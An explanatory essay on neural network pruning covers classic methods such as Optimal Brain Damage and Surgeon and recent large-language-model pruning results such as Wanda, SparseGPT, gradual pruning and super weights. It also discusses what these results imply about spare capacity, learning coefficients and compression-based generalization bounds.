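# What the prunability of trained neural networks shows about how they compute

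## What pruning is and what it could show

Neural network pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, usually by setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s to make them smaller and cheaper to run. They have repeatedly found that a network can lose a large share of its weights, sometimes nine in ten, with little change in its test score. It is much less clear what this implies about how the network computes, or whether the deleted weights were doing anything.

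### The parts of a network, and how to score it

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a single output. Training adjusts the weights, which make up nearly all of a network's parameters. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

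A language model is a network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Such models range in size from under a billion parameters to many trillions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The standard design, the transformer, has attention heads in its layers as well as ordinary units. At each position in the text, an attention head weights the earlier tokens by importance and carries information forward from the important ones. Some heads, for instance, link a direct object to its verb.

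Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, uses the example of a toy language with three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on a text of four reds and one blue. Because green never appears in that text, a model that gave red 0.9, blue 0.1 and green zero would have a lower perplexity, 1.72, but its loss would be infinite on the first green.

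*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) represents a network as f(x; W), with input x and weights W, and a pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′). The mask M has a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, and ⊙ multiplies M and W′ entry by entry. W′ may differ from W because the surviving weights may also change. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a mask with seven zeros in ten entries gives a sparsity of 70%. The part the mask keeps is called a subnetwork, and the original, with all its weights, is called the dense network.

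Pruning can set individual weights to zero anywhere in the network, or it can remove whole units, attention heads or layers, which is called structured pruning. Scattered zeros save little computing time without special hardware or software, as *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) explains, whereas structured pruning leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Deleting single weights usually allows higher sparsity for the same accuracy, according to *SPRUNN* (2026). The two methods also give different evidence about how a network computes, because deleting a head removes everything it did, whereas a head that has lost half its weights may still do most of what it did before.

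Retraining affects what a pruning result shows even more. In one-shot pruning, engineers delete weights in a single step and leave the rest unchanged. If the network still does well, the remaining weights already held everything the test requires. More often, at least in the older work, engineers train the remaining weights further, and many repeat the deleting and retraining several times. Success then shows only that a network of that size and shape can do the task, since the remaining weights may have relearned what was lost. Retraining a large language model is often prohibitively expensive, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes, so pruning methods made for these models mostly avoid it.

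### Which weights to delete

The simplest method is magnitude pruning, which sorts the weights by absolute value and deletes the smallest. A weight multiplies its input, so a weight near zero adds little to the sum unless the input is large. The effect of deleting it also depends on how sensitive the rest of the network is to that sum.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), proposed to delete the weights whose removal would raise the loss least. One could measure this directly by deleting each weight in turn and testing the network again, but that takes a full test per weight. They estimated it instead, from the shape of the loss around the trained network. If a single weight changes by a small amount δ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss E as

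ΔE ≈ g·δ + ½·h·δ²

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and h is its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Training has ended at a minimum, or so the method assumes, and at a minimum the slope is zero. The first term drops out. Deleting a weight of size w means changing it by δ = −w, which leaves the score

s = ½·h·w²

Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 200 would raise the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1.0, while deleting a weight of 1.0 with curvature 0.5 would raise it by ½ × 0.5 × 1.0² = 0.25. It therefore deletes the larger weight, whereas magnitude pruning deletes the smaller one.

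The formula also assumes that the expansion's third-order and higher terms can be ignored, along with its cross terms, which measure how the effect of deleting one weight depends on what happens to another. Le Cun and colleagues tested these assumptions on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits from zip codes. The summed scores predicted the rise in the loss well until about 800 parameters (some 30%) had been deleted, then underestimated it. With retraining, they could delete about 60% and keep almost the same performance on both training and test data. Deleting by magnitude did clearly worse than deleting by score, and random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same chart.

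Hassibi and Stork improved on this in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* by including the cross terms, and named their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. It uses the full Hessian matrix H, which contains all the curvatures and cross terms. For each weight q, it finds the adjustment to the whole network that sets q to zero while raising the loss least. The resulting score is w²/(2·[H⁻¹]qq), where [H⁻¹]qq is the diagonal entry for q in the inverse of the Hessian. The same calculation gives the correction to make to every surviving weight. If all the cross terms are zero, this reduces to the earlier score, ½·h·w², and if all the curvatures are also equal, it ranks weights by magnitude.

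Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect. Each equals 1.0 and has curvature 2, and the cross term between them is 1.8. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a score of 1.0. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each 0.19, because when one is deleted it raises the other from 1.0 to 1.9, which cancels most of the increase in loss. Deleting both raises the loss by 3.8, nearly twice the sum of the two Optimal Brain Damage scores.

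Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they tried. In a nine-weight network that computed "one or the other but not both", magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. But it requires the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights. That means over six million entries for 2,600 weights and 10¹⁸ for a billion.

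Most later work went back to pruning by magnitude, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). The best-known result came in 2015, when Han and colleagues trained a network, deleted its unimportant connections and retrained what was left. Blalock and colleagues point out that Han's group was reintroducing a rule that Janowsky had published in 1989. The method cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million (about 89% sparsity), and VGG-16, a larger one, from 138 million to 10.3 million (about 93%). After retraining, neither had lost accuracy.

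Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers and found the basic result in a large fraction of them. Light pruning sometimes raised accuracy. Careful methods beat random deletion when they removed many weights, but not always when they removed few. So when few weights are removed, a method's choice of a particular weight may tell us very little about that weight.

### Four deletions from a spam filter

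A toy spam filter shows that a score can stay unchanged after pruning for very different reasons. The filter adds up points from its units and marks an email as spam if the total reaches 2. One unit is dead and outputs zero for every email. Two identical units each add 2 points for mentioning lottery winnings. Two other units follow different rules, also worth 2 points each. The link rule fires when a link's visible text does not match its real address, and the threat rule fires on wording like "your account will be closed". Another unit adds 2 points for spam phrases in Portuguese. The last unit subtracts 1 point if the sender is in the user's address book.

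The test has 1,000 emails, all in English, and the filter sorts 970 correctly. The link rule and the threat rule give the same result on 980 of the emails. In the test, no email from an address-book sender sets off any of the other units.

Deleting the dead unit leaves the score at 970. It wouldn't change the score on any other test either, because every possible email still gets the same total.

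Deleting one of the lottery units again gives a score of 970. Lottery emails now total 2 points instead of 4, which is still enough. But lottery spam from a friend's hijacked account, which used to total 3 points after the deduction for a known sender, now totals 1 and gets through. While both lottery units were present, each looked as unnecessary as the dead unit. Now the remaining one can't be removed, because deleting both lets all the lottery spam in.

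The threat rule is a harder case. Suppose that, of the 20 emails on which the two rules differ, the threat rule alone fires on ten, and no other unit fires on these. Six are spam and four are genuine warnings from a bank. Without the threat rule, the filter misses the six but correctly lets the four through, so ten verdicts change while the score falls by only two, to 968. Now suppose new scams arrive that contain no links and ask people to phone a number. The pruned filter misses all of them, including those with threats, which the original filter would catch. A filter without the link rule would still catch the threatening phone scams but would miss politely worded emails with disguised links. The test gives almost no reason to prefer one deletion over the other.

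Deleting the Portuguese unit leaves the score at exactly 970 because the unit never fired during the test. On this evidence, it looks the same as the dead unit. But when Portuguese spam arrives, the pruned network lets all of it through.

Something close to this happens in very small real networks. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trained a network with four on-off inputs to switch on when the first two were both on and, as an exception, when all four were off. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception. Without the exception unit, the network still gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, and it would score 100% on a test that happened to omit the all-off input.

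*N-gram Language Models* gives the standard advice that a test set should reflect the language the model will be used on. That seems feasible for one person's inbox, but it is hard to see how any test could cover everything a general-purpose language model is used for. Much of the classic evidence on pruning comes from narrower tests. Nearly all the papers that Blalock and colleagues surveyed measured quality by accuracy at classifying images. The choice of measure matters even when the inputs stay the same. When Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a digit-reading network, its squared error on the test data rose by 50%, but it classified more of the test digits correctly.

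### Used now, or needed for training

Whether a weight counts as used can therefore depend on which other weights are still in place. The lottery units show one way a single deletion can mislead. Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) found the reverse in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*. They trained a small network to compute the cosine function and deleted its neurons one at a time. At one point the error rose sharply, then fell back to almost nothing a few deletions later. The deleted neurons had been cancelling one another out, so removing only some of them raised the error, even though the network could do without the whole group.

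Whether a weight was needed for training is a separate question, and the finished network may not show the answer. Mozer and Smolensky trained networks on a switching task, in which two control inputs select which of four data inputs to copy to the output. With four hidden units, 17% of the training runs never reached a solution. With eight, every run did, and the networks still solved the task after they were trimmed back to four units, with retraining after each cut. So four units are enough to do the task, but the extra four made it easier to learn. The dead unit in the spam filter could also have helped during training.

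Pruning can also remove inputs that a trained network uses. In another of their experiments, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features. The network used nearly all of them, because six were partly correlated with the answer, although two were enough for the task. They trimmed the network to a sufficient pair in all 100 runs.

There are four main explanations for why so many weights can be removed, and each may be right about some of the weights in the same network. The simplest is that the removable weights are spare capacity, which the trained function does not need on any input of interest. Second, the weights may have helped the network reach a good solution during training but have no use now. The idea of "winning tickets", small subnetworks that could have learned the task alone from their original starting weights, is part of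 this debate. Third, the network may hold many overlapping heuristics, simple rules that work in some contexts and fail in others, and one of them can be removed because copies or alternatives cover the same test inputs. Fourth, very little may be redundant, and the tests may leave out the inputs on which the damage would show.

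## How much can be removed from large language models

How much of a large language model can be removed depends heavily on how engineers choose the weights and what they do afterwards. Magnitude pruning, the rule behind the classic results on image classifiers, did badly at first. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) used it to prune OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in one shot. The model kept its accuracy up to about 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%. With a new method, also called SparseGPT, they reached 50–60% sparsity in one shot with only a small loss of accuracy. So the model could do without some 100 billion of its weights, but a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it could be removed.

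### Small weights on large inputs

A small weight can matter if its input is large. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.1 on one input and 0.5 on another. Over a sample of text, the first input has a norm of 20 and the second a norm of 1. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values, a measure of the input's overall size.) Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1 weight, even though its contribution to the output has a norm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while the other weight's contribution has a norm of only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

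Magnitude pruning ignores the size of a weight's inputs, which matters when those sizes differ greatly. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Dettmers and colleagues, who found that in language models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few features have values about 100 times larger than is typical. Setting those features to zero badly damages the model's predictions. A small weight that multiplies such a feature can therefore matter far more than its size suggests, but magnitude pruning removes it along with the other small weights.

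The method that Sun and colleagues proposed, Wanda, scores each weight by the product in the example:

S = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the weight's input. They estimate the norms by running 128 passages of web text through the model. Then, for each unit separately, they delete the weights with the lowest scores (half of them, if the target is 50% sparsity). They leave the other weights alone and go on to the next layer, whose inputs now come from layers they have already pruned. Comparing weights only within a unit worked better than comparing them across a whole layer, a difference they did not find in image classifiers.

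Wanda is close to Optimal Brain Damage, which scores a weight w by ½·h·w², where h is the curvature of the whole network's loss with respect to w. If the squared error in one unit's output replaces that loss, h is 2‖x‖² and the score becomes w²‖x‖², the square of Wanda's score.

Sun and colleagues tested Wanda on LLaMA, a family of openly available language models from Meta. At 50% sparsity, the 65-billion-parameter version averaged 66.7% on seven tests, mostly multiple-choice, compared with 67.0% for the dense network and 62.7% after magnitude pruning. The 7-billion-parameter version fell further, from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so half of the larger model's trained weights were enough to nearly match the dense network's average on these tests.

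### Repairing each layer after the cuts

SparseGPT also works through the model layer by layer, but it adjusts the weights it keeps. Let W be a layer's weights, X its inputs on some sample text and Ŵ the pruned weights. The aim is to minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

so that the pruned layer's outputs stay as close as possible to the original ones. Whether the model still predicts the next token correctly does not enter into the calculation.

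Optimal Brain Surgeon solves problems of this kind, and its formulas are exact here because the squared error is a quadratic function of the weights. The Hessian is also much smaller than the one Hassibi and Stork needed, with an entry for each pair of inputs to the layer instead of each pair of weights in the network. Every unit in the layer has the same Hessian because they all receive the same inputs.

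Suppose the two inputs in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.8 (taken about zero). Deleting the 0.5 weight without changing the other leaves a squared error of 0.25. Raising the other weight from 0.1 to 0.12 reduces the error to 0.09, because the large input can partly replace the small one.

Doing this exactly would take too long for a large layer. Each unit loses a different set of weights, so each would need its own inverse Hessian. Frantar and Alistarh get around this by taking the inputs in a fixed order, left to right across the weight matrix:

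1. For the next 128 inputs, score every weight by w²/[H⁻¹]qq and mark the lowest-scoring ones for deletion.
2. Take the first of these inputs. Wherever a unit has a marked weight on it, set the weight to zero and adjust that unit's weights on later inputs to cancel as much of the error as possible.
3. Freeze all the weights on that input and move to the next one.
4. After 128 inputs, score the next group, using the weights as they now stand.

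At every step, all the units have the same inputs left to adjust, so they can share one matrix inverse. This sharing made it possible to prune OPT-175B in under 4.5 hours on a single GPU.

But when weights near the end of the order are removed, few others are left to compensate for them. In *ROSE*, Su and Wang (2026) found an attention layer in LLaMA-2-7B where the largest weights cluster in one late group, and the error jumped when the algorithm reached it. Pruning that group earlier reduced the layer's final error. But their reordered version only cut the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B at 80% sparsity from 203 to 172, still far above the dense network's 6.14, so the order can't be the main obstacle.

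Su and Wang also measured how much each method changes a layer's output. In another attention layer of LLaMA-2-7B, at 70% sparsity, the relative error was 22% with magnitude pruning, 14% with Wanda and 9% with SparseGPT. At 90% sparsity, it was 50%, 36% and 24%. Even the smallest of these errors is large for a single layer, and it distorts the inputs to every later layer.

### Going beyond 60%

On LLaMA-2-7B, one-shot SparseGPT raises the perplexity from 5.47 to 26 at 70% sparsity, 1,514 at 90% and 5,619 at 95%. (Guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000.) Results like these led many researchers to think that language models could not be pruned much beyond 50–60%, although smaller networks of other kinds had often reached 90% sparsity with retraining.

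Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, argued that this limit came from pruning one layer at a time. Small errors in each layer compound, and earlier layers stay fixed while later ones change. Perhaps more fundamentally, the best sparse network may not reproduce the dense network's intermediate outputs, because it only has to predict the next token well.

The pruning method ELSA trains the whole model on next-token prediction while pushing it towards sparsity. It keeps two copies of the weights, one dense and one sparse. Training lowers the loss of the dense copy and also pulls it towards the sparse one. At intervals, ELSA rebuilds the sparse copy from the dense one, setting all but the most important weights to zero. It also accumulates the remaining differences between the copies and uses them to correct the next round, until the copies agree. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B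 pruned with ELSA had a perplexity of about 27 on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. The best layer-by-layer method in the same comparison gave 249.

The same research group went further in September 2026, with older ingredients. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, combined a version of the Optimal Brain Damage score with gradual deletion and ordinary training. Starting from the trained LLaMA-2-7B, they trained it for another 4,000 steps, on 524 million tokens of text. During the first 2,000 steps, they stopped every 40 steps to delete more weights. Each time, they gave every weight the score

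s = ½·v·w²

where v is a running average of the squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam, the standard training algorithm they used, computes this average anyway, and it serves as a cheap estimate of the curvature h. They then deleted the lowest-scoring weights in the whole network, using a single threshold, so some layers lost a larger share than others.

A fixed schedule sets how many weights must be gone at each point. If S is the final sparsity and p is the fraction of the pruning phase that has passed, the current sparsity is

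S · (1 − (1 − p)³)

Pruning removes most of the weights early and slows as the model nears its target sparsity. For a target of 95%, the model is 55% sparse after a quarter of the pruning phase, 83% halfway through and almost 94% after three quarters. For the final 2,000 steps, the mask stays fixed while the surviving weights continue to train.

Jang and colleagues' pruning method gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of 7.52 at 70% sparsity, 11.60 at 90%, 13.48 at 95% and 19.67 at 99%. Pruning to 95% sparsity took 10.3 hours on four GPUs, while SparseGPT, a one-shot method, took a quarter of an hour on one.

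At 70% sparsity, the choice of which weights to keep made very little difference after retraining. Jang and colleagues also took the masks from one-shot methods and retrained the surviving weights on the same number of tokens. Perplexity fell from 26 to 7.74 with SparseGPT's mask and from about 44,000 to 7.72 with the magnitude-pruning mask. The surviving weights had evidently relearned much of what was lost in pruning.

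The procedure matters more at higher sparsity. With 99% of the weights removed, SparseGPT followed by retraining gave 35.53, while gradual deletion gave 19.67. When Jang and colleagues used their own score but made all the deletions at once before retraining, the result was almost unchanged at 70% sparsity but rose to about 28 at 99%.

The amount of training matters too. With ELSA's training text and smaller budget of 67 million tokens, the method of Jang and colleagues reached a perplexity of 24.34 at 95% sparsity, rather than 13.48. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, independently developed a similar method. They also delete weights gradually, but train only a small subset of the remaining weights and change that subset as pruning goes on. With 67 million tokens, they reached 20.98 at 90% sparsity, 28.56 at 95% and 46.13 at 99%. When they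 ran ELSA themselves at 90%, they got 27.98, close to the original figure. So the basic finding, that a language model can still work with a tenth of its weights, doesn't rest on one group's experiments. The perplexity at a given sparsity depends partly on the training budget, and might well fall further with more training.

### What counts as a small loss

A perplexity of 13.48 looks excellent beside 5,619 and rather poor beside 5.47. It helps to convert these figures back into loss per token. The loss that pruning adds is

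added loss = ln(pruned perplexity ÷ dense perplexity)

At 70% sparsity, the loss increases by ln(7.52 ÷ 5.47), or about 0.32 nats per token. At 95%, it increases by about 0.90 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm. The accuracies below are averages over seven tests, where random guessing would average about 36%.

| Sparsity of LLaMA-2-7B | Perplexity, one-shot SparseGPT | Perplexity, SparseGPT then retraining | Perplexity, gradual pruning with training | Added loss, gradual pruning (nats per token) | Mean accuracy, gradual pruning |
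|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 0 | 59.7% |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 | 0.32 | 52.1% |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 | 0.75 | 42.3% |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 | 0.90 | 39.7% |
| 99% | no valid result | 35.53 | 19.67 | 1.28 | 37.8% |

An added loss of 0.32 nats lowers the probability the model gives to the actual next token by about 27%, taking the geometric mean over the text. An added loss of 0.90 nats lowers it by 59%. The dense LLaMA-2-13B has a perplexity of 4.88, so its loss is only 0.11 nats lower than that of the 7-billion-parameter model. Deleting 70% of the smaller model's weights therefore raises the loss nearly three times as much as replacing the larger model with the smaller one.

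Pruning looks more damaging when measured by accuracy. The dense network scores about 24 percentage points above guessing, but this lead shrinks to 16 points at 70% sparsity, 4 at 95% and 2 at 99%. Accuracy can fall even more on tasks that take several steps of reasoning. When Jang and colleagues pruned another model, Qwen3-8B, to 70% sparsity, its score on school maths problems fell from 88% to 28%.

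An engineer who needs a model to fit on a small device may gladly accept 0.32 nats of added loss. But this result doesn't clearly show that the model had that much spare capacity, because removing truly spare capacity would add no loss, even without retraining. None of these methods achieves that at 70% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B. The one-shot results at 50% sparsity come much closer, at least for the largest models and on the tests that Sun and colleagues used.

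### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Some individual weights are indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy fell from 70% to 35%. The rise in perplexity equals an added loss of 5.4 nats, about as much as one-shot SparseGPT causes by deleting 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights. Yu and colleagues then restored the weight and deleted the 7,000 largest others, some of them larger than the restored one. Perplexity rose only to 6.08, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

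They called such weights super weights and found between one and six in each of the models they list. All of them are in the "down projection", the last weight matrix in the part of a layer made of ordinary units rather than attention heads, and most are in early layers. The input to a super weight is already unusually large, and the weight amplifies it into an enormous value. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, then carry this value through the rest of the network. The value has the same size and position whatever the prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) had described such values. It found that a very few activations are up to 100,000 times larger than the others and act roughly like constants that the model adds into its later computations.

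Without its super weight, Llama-7B gives too much probability to very common tokens. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%. After the deletion, the model's top choice is "the", at 9%. Losing the enormous value explains only part of this damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but put the value back by hand, average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, less than half of the way back to the intact model's accuracy.

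Super weights are compatible with 90% sparsity. Wanda gives a high score to a large weight on a very large input, and magnitude pruning would probably keep that weight too. But super weights show how unevenly importance is spread. A sparsity figure measures how many weights a model can lose when they are chosen well, and the model can still depend completely on a few of the weights that remain.

It is less clear how general super weights are. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for them in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. All the models in this small test had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel set the candidates to zero. Its candidates were in three experts already identified in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language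 Models*, which reports that deleting three of 6,144 experts makes Qwen3-30B-A3B's output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel found that zeroing one weight in each of the three was enough to disrupt the model. Wesel hypothesizes that the other models are more robust because their training spreads the work more evenly over the experts.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the original experiment on five ordinary models, using the positions published by Yu and colleagues. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. A model can apparently lose the ability to write text and still rank four given answers fairly well.

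Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. That conclusion seems too strong, because they had no published super weight positions for these models and instead deleted the two largest weights in the down projections. The original study had already found that size is a poor way to identify super weights. A super weight shows up as a spike in the values going into and out of its matrix.

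One of the five was Llama-3.2-1B, and another study found a similar weak point in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for small sets of neurons that the models could not work without. They added noise to the input, ranked the neurons by how much their outputs changed, and set them to zero one by one, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing four neurons raised perplexity from 18 to over a million. In the other models, it typically took three to nine neurons, though one took 28. These are whole neurons, so the result doesn't prove that removing a single weight would have the same effect, but most of them were again in the down projections.

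The damage tends to come suddenly. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France as they removed its three critical neurons one at a time. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after the first removal and 46% after the second, when "Paris" was still its top answer. After the third, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above "Paris".

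## The view that removable weights are spare capacity

Language models depend completely on a few of their weights but may not need most of the others. According to the spare-capacity view, engineers build networks larger than their tasks require, and pruning removes the surplus.

The view looks strongest for small networks on easy tasks. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, trained two small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on KMNIST, a harder set of Japanese characters. They deleted the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps and retrained the network after each one. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss of accuracy. The simpler network collapsed abruptly when about 1% of its connections were left. Its accuracy began to fall earlier on KMNIST, which is what we would expect if a harder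 task leaves less spare capacity.

The surviving weights hardly changed over a typical stretch of 100 steps, so they can't have taken over much of the removed weights' function at any one time. But small changes can add up over 5,000 steps, and performance fell quickly without the retraining.

### Many settings for the same function

The two lottery units in the spam filter show why a surplus makes pruning possible. Each adds 2 points, but any other split of the combined 4 points, such as 3 and 1, would give every email the same total, so the filter would compute the same function. One such split is 4 and 0, where the second unit does nothing and can be removed.

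This works on any scale if the requirements are linear. If a set of weights can satisfy k linear equations, it can do so with at most k non-zero weights. A million weights needed to satisfy 50,000 such equations could therefore be 95% sparse. Reaching that solution may mean changing the remaining weights, as SparseGPT does.

The requirements on a real network are not linear, so counting its spare parameters is harder. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many equivalent settings, offers a way to do it. Take the region of parameter space around a trained network, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks,

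V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, the multiplicity, controls a slower correction. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, because many settings are nearly as good as the best one.

If a network has only two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, so λ = 1.

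Now suppose that the weights act one after the other, so the output is a·b·x, and that the right answer is always zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The good settings form a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is

4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ = ½ and m = 2. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc a hundredfold, from 0.031 to 0.00031, but shrinks the cross only about sixfold, from 1.32 to 0.22.

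If a model has d parameters and every direction of change affects its function, λ is d/2. This makes 2λ a natural measure of the effective number of parameters. It is two for the loss a² + b² and one for the loss a²b². Pruning can remove the spare parameter in a²b², since setting either weight to zero leaves the loss at zero.

### Does the learning coefficient predict compression?

The learning coefficient also measures how precisely one has to specify the weights. Picking out a setting within ε of the best takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits, or (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. A model with a lower coefficient should therefore tolerate coarser rounding of its weights.

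Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models that were all trained on the same text in the same order. They used versions with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at various points during training. Their main method was quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. For each saved model, they found the fewest values that kept the added loss within 0.5 nats per token, a generous allowance that lets perplexity rise by 65%.

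Within each model's training run, the precision needed rose almost linearly with the estimated learning coefficient. The line explained at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), although the fits left out some of the saved models. This fit is impressive but slightly less telling than it seems, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted precision against training steps.

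The estimates also can't be used as parameter counts. They came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves consider unrealistic, and they depend on the settings of the estimation procedure. At best, they can be used to compare stages of one model's training.

The other compression methods gave weaker results. One was factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. The share of parameters a model needed mostly rose with its learning coefficient, but levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

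Urdshals and colleagues tested pruning by deleting attention heads at random and retraining the models for 1,000 steps. The resulting loss curves were so uneven that the researchers did not compare them with the learning coefficient. They did not try deleting individual weights. Their strong result is therefore about quantization, which keeps nearly all the weights but stores them less precisely.

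### Intrinsic dimension

Another way to count the parameters that matter is to restrict training itself. Instead of adjusting all the weights θ freely, one sets

θ = θ₀ + P·w

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of d numbers. Training changes only w, so the network can move only within a d-dimensional slice of parameter space. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance.

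Aghajanyan and colleagues, whose result Urdshals and colleagues cite, adapted RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task by training just 200 numbers. It reached 90% of the performance that full training gives. But those 200 numbers describe a change to a model that had already learned a great deal and that keeps all 335 million parameters. The result doesn't show how many of those parameters could be removed.

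### Guarantees from compression

Compression may also explain why large networks do well on new data. Only a limited number of networks fit into a small file, so if one of them matches a large training set, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. In 2018, Arora, Ge and colleagues used compression to derive generalization bounds, which are guarantees about how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data.

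Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to text. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where C is the size of the compressed model in bits, m is here the number of training documents and Δ is the range of possible losses. With 10 million documents, a model that fits into a million bits pays a penalty of about 0.19Δ. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, would pay about 8.3Δ at 16 bits per weight, which makes the guarantee worthless.

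To get a small enough file, Lotfi and colleagues trained new models in a restricted form called SubLoRA. Training started from random weights and could change only some of the matrices. Each change had to be a product of two thin matrices whose entries lay in a random low-dimensional slice, as in the measurement of intrinsic dimension. Storing such a model takes little more than its coordinates in the slice and the seed of the random number generator. The best version of GPT-2 small was guaranteed to have a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for giving every token equal probability.

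But the restricted model predicted text very badly. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token (a perplexity of nearly 1,500), while a model of the same design with ordinary training had a loss of 4.35 (a perplexity of about 20). Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted model's writing was often ungrammatical. A fair objection is that the result shows how small a language model can be if it is allowed to perform badly, which is very little evidence about the spare capacity of a good one.

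They also concluded that larger models are more compressible, but their evidence is weak. The guarantee improved only from 12.12 bits at 124 million parameters to 12.10 at 773 million and 12.01 at 849 million.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) responded to the complaint about text quality in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by deriving a bound that counts tokens instead of documents. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the compressed file can be far larger, so they could use models with ordinary training and only quantize them. For LLaMA-2-7B at 2 bits per weight, they got a guarantee of 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for guessing.

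This answers the objection, since LLaMA-2-7B writes good text. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it covers only new continuations of passages in the data, not new passages. It also gets weaker with size in this family, at 4.51 bits for the 13-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion one, so these results don't support the earlier claim about larger models.

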